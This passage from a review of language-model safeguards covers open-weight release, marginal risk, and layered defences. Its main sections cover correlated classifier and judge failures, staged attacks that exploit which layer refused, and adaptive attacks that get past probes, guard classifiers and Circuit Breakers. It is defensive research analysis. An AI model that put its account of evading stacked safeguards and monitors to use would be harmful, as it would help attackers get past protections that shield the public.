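The provider also controls the training. Zloczower and colleagues describe a defence called Antibody, which has a stage that changes how much each of the customer's examples counts during fine-tuning. That stage is useless for open weights, because an attacker would leave it out. A limit on training steps is a written rule that the provider can enforce exactly, but the provider would have to count steps across jobs if customers can keep training a model they have already fine-tuned.

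These advantages help only if the provider uses them. In 2025, *Jailbreak-Tuning* reported that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock had moderation systems to prevent harmful fine-tuning, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

The developer of a downloadable model can include a classifier and a recipient check in the download, but these run separately from the weights. The weights produce the same answer whether or not the classifier is running, so a user can bypass it by not starting it. Identity checks, request limits and bans no longer apply because they ran on the developer's server, and the user's requests no longer go there. The developer has no logs to examine, and a patch reaches only people who choose to install it. Qi and colleagues describe moderation, monitoring and access controls as inapplicable once the weights are open.

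The customer records may still be safe if they are in a database the attacker can't open. For the pathogen, the developer has to rely on the model's lack of knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that control over the training data is the most robust defence for open-weight models, and Kuo and colleagues think truly robust safety for them will probably require removing harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusal. Both conclusions are based largely on the weakness of the alternatives, so they support the claim that filtering is the best option left more than the claim that it is good enough.

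Since nobody can recall published weights, Casper and colleagues call for more research on releasing models in stages. A developer would offer partial access first, watch for unexpected uses, and adjust the safeguards or the release plan before publishing the weights.

### The case for open release

Because Narayanan and Kapoor think defences belong outside the model, they argue that open and closed models may not differ much in safety. They suggest measuring *marginal risk*, the harm a released model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. By their account, the marginal risk of open models was low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities but substantial for sexual images of people who had not consented.

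This argument is convincing for phishing, because an email scanner works the same way whoever runs the model. It is weaker for harms that a company can best stop on its own server, and Narayanan and Kapoor list monitoring as a notable potential advantage of closed models. Marginal risk also changes as models improve. Their judgement about cybersecurity dates from 2024, and by 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anyone using that judgement to support a release today would first have to measure the risk again.

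Narayanan and Kapoor also allow a few exceptions to their rule, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The model doesn't need any context to refuse those. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The record supports Cullen. The developer of a payment agent can put a guarantee in the code that approves each transfer, but if a biology model is released for download, its developer has to work on the weights or the training data.

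## Whether several layers together are stronger

*Defence in depth* means using several safeguards at once, so that an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them. The safeguards can come from different layers, such as a probe and a text classifier, or from the same layer, such as two text classifiers. Safety engineers often compare them to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places.

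Combining layers is attractive because no single safeguard for language models is reliable enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, and the single technique is the better choice.

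*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) uses a simplified model to argue that a few more or better defences may offset an exponential increase in the number of independent attackers. For example, a new safeguard that stops 999 of every 1,000 attacks would cancel out a thousandfold rise in attacks, but only if it is equally effective against the attacks that get past the other safeguards.

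### What correlated failures cost

Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.01% of attacks get past both. If they have exactly the same blind spots, 1% do, and the second safeguard adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and P is the share of attacks that both safeguards miss. The correlation ρ is 0 if the misses are independent. If the two rates are equal, ρ is 1 when both safeguards miss exactly the same attacks. In the example, a correlation of 0.1 raises P from 0.01% to about 0.11%, and a correlation of 0.4 raises it to about 0.41%. At 0.4, the second safeguard still stops more than half of the attacks that get past the first, but a developer who multiplied the miss rates would underestimate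 P by a factor of about 40.

All these figures are based on a fixed mix of attacks. An attacker who can keep trying will look for the attacks that both safeguards miss, however rare they are in the mix.

### What a refusal reveals

Even independent safeguards offer much less protection if an attacker can work on them one at a time. Suppose an input classifier and an output classifier each let through one attempt in 1,000. If the service reveals which one blocked an attempt, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries to get past the first. They can then keep what worked and get past the second with about 1,000 more, or about 2,000 in total.

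If all failures look the same, the attacker can't tell when half of the attack is working, so both halves have to succeed in the same attempt. That happens about once in a million tries. With three safeguards, the attacker needs 3,000 tries if the failures look different and a billion if they look the same. The million and billion figures are upper limits, because attackers usually have other clues.

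In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a system with one classifier on a model's input and another on its output. An attack built against one safeguard at a time succeeded on 71% of a set of clearly harmful requests, while conventional attacks succeeded on 0%. When the researchers developed the attack on a different system, it succeeded on 33%. The classifiers were probably much smaller than commercial ones, but they were allowed to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most companies would accept.

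At the time, the interface for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and attackers could work it out for GPT-5 from a series of queries. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers:

- make all refusals look alike, for example by having the guarded model write the refusal even when a classifier did the blocking;
- hide differences in timing by running a request through every stage, even after an early stage has flagged it;
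- keep the classifiers private, and avoid releasing close relatives of them as open models or moderation services that attackers could practise on;
- make the classifiers unlike any model an attacker could use as a substitute, by fine-tuning them on private data or starting from an unpublished model.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), the researchers' summary of their work, adds that developers should test the whole system against attacks designed to beat several safeguards.

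This is good advice, though the first point, hiding the source of a refusal, leaves honest users unsure whether to reword a question or give up. Attackers also still get some feedback. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers needed to see only whether the system had blocked an input.

Researchers also disagree about what the second classifier should read. McKenzie and colleagues showed theirs only the model's output, so that text that fooled the input classifier wouldn't also fool the second. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the request too, which helps it catch answers in code. A developer could use both kinds. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option but chose the simpler system with only an exchange classifier.

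### Which safeguards make the same mistakes

Language models doing the same job tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging the same items provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Errors overlapped even more among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. These studies did not measure attacks on safeguards, but they suggest that buying a second classifier from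 another company may help less than expected.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured shared errors in systems that approve or block an agent's actions. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that the system should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, both models would have missed about 6 of the same actions, but both missed 29.

A set of 174 written rules, which look for patterns in the text of an action, missed 13.4%. When Yang paired the rules with one of the same judges, both missed only 7 actions, close to the 8 that independence predicts. Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent safeguards:

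n = ln P / ln g

P is the share of actions that every safeguard missed, and g is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. For the two judges, ln P / ln g is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added only about a third of a safeguard. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to about 2.1 safeguards.

The rules probably did well because they don't use a language model. But nobody in this test was trying to evade them, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write a command that matched none. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a separate collection that covered cloud systems and other subjects they weren't designed for. Yang found no significant correlation between the rules and the judges, but the data were too limited to establish independence.

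A safeguard's own score can be a poor measure of what it adds to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions passed to a human reviewer as misses, but the extra rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

Some learned classifiers combine well. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compared every pair of seven monitors on 344 requests. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 163, not far above the 149 expected if their misses were independent. Another pair missed 190, where 192 were expected. Developers therefore need to measure the pair they plan to use.

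That comparison limited each pair to false alarms on 1% of harmless requests. When WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard were each allowed 1%, together they missed only 108 requests, but false alarms rose to 1.8%. A second monitor can look more useful than it is, because some of the improvement comes from refusing harmless requests more often.

### Attacking the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a weak open model from 2023, first separately and then together. The attack adapted to whichever safeguards were present. One of the seven, a guard classifier, was much stronger than the others, so the researchers also tested the other six without it:

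| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% |
| Best of the six weaker safeguards | 65% |
| Six weaker safeguards together, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| Six weaker safeguards together, measured | 57% |
| Guard classifier alone | 3% |
| All seven together | 2% |

The six weaker safeguards were stronger together than alone, but the gain was less than half what the separate tests predicted. The researchers also attacked four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone. Adding all six to the guard classifier made no measurable difference to security.

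Combining the safeguards made a large difference to ordinary users. The guard classifier alone refused 26% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, while the full system refused 83%. Based on tests of each safeguard separately, the expected rate was 60%. The refusals beyond that 60% were for prompts that no single safeguard had caused the system to refuse, so they came from interactions between the safeguards.

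A system that relies on one strong safeguard can also fail when the attacker changes. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to rewrite the requests, attacks got past the guard classifier 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many tries.

Safeguards can also fail together because the model answers some harmful requests more readily than others. These differences between requests explained 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards. If they are the main cause, replacing one safeguard with a different kind may help less than making the model itself less likely to answer harmful requests. The share fell to 34% on Llama 2, which refuses more readily. Both models are small and old, and all the attacks used a single message.

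### Probes combined with text classifiers

A probe and a text classifier seem a better combination, because the probe uses the guarded model's activations while the classifier forms its own representation of the text. Cunningham and colleagues compared their scores on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had attacked Anthropic's systems. The probe and a text classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

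The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which would have inflated the results, although equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier. The bigger concern is that the attacks were fixed. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, a simple probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 that an attack had adapted to evade it. A probe could therefore appear to complement other layers in a fixed test but add nothing against an attacker who targets it. Anthropic's bounty is better evidence for the company's own combination, because participants attacked the probe and classifier together and found only one high-risk vulnerability.

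Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking detectors doesn't solve the robustness problem, and report that their adaptive attacks still worked when they combined several. However, their audit mainly measured each defence separately, so they have less evidence for this claim than for their results on single detectors. Three of their four detectors were also small classifiers of the same type, trained on known attacks, so they would probably miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks.

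These findings are compatible. A second safeguard can catch many attacks that the first misses, but a determined attacker still finds one that gets past both.

### Filtered models with Circuit Breakers

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering combined with Circuit Breakers, and each safeguard covers a weakness in the other. Circuit Breakers can keep a filtered model from using a dangerous document that someone supplies, and filtering holds up much better than Circuit Breakers under fine-tuning.

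Adding Circuit Breakers to filtered models improved their resistance to prompts containing 16 example questions with answers, and to direct changes to their activations. The combined models also resisted answering biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They performed about the same on other tests as models with filtering alone.

No model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text, probably because fine-tuning removes the effect of Circuit Breakers and the text then provides the knowledge that the filter kept out. Someone who holds the weights can always test these steps separately, even if the refusal message is changed, so the effort for each step adds up, as in the 2,000-try example, instead of multiplying.

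The researchers also tried training the models on deliberately false biology documents. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect the documents made the models better at guessing the answers.

### Choosing a combination

The most useful combinations pair safeguards that an attacker has to beat in different ways. For an agent, a written rule and a classifier are a good pair. If the rule allows payments only to approved accounts, that limit holds even when the classifier fails, and the classifier may catch a harmful payment that the rule permits. For a chat service, pairing a probe with a text classifier is promising, though the evidence comes mainly from one company.

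Filtering can also be combined with an access rule on a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge out of the model and put it in a database that only trusted users' sessions can search. Someone who jailbroke the model from an ordinary account would have to supply the missing information themselves.

Extra language-model judges, or several classifiers trained on the same known attacks, are more likely to share a weakness. Refusal training and steering are also more likely to share one when both rely on the same refusal direction.

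Multiplying the miss rates of learned safeguards doesn't produce a safety guarantee, because the result is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, and researchers can measure that only on attacks they already have. Adding five classifiers to a payment check may make the agent safer in other ways, but the guarantee still covers only payments.
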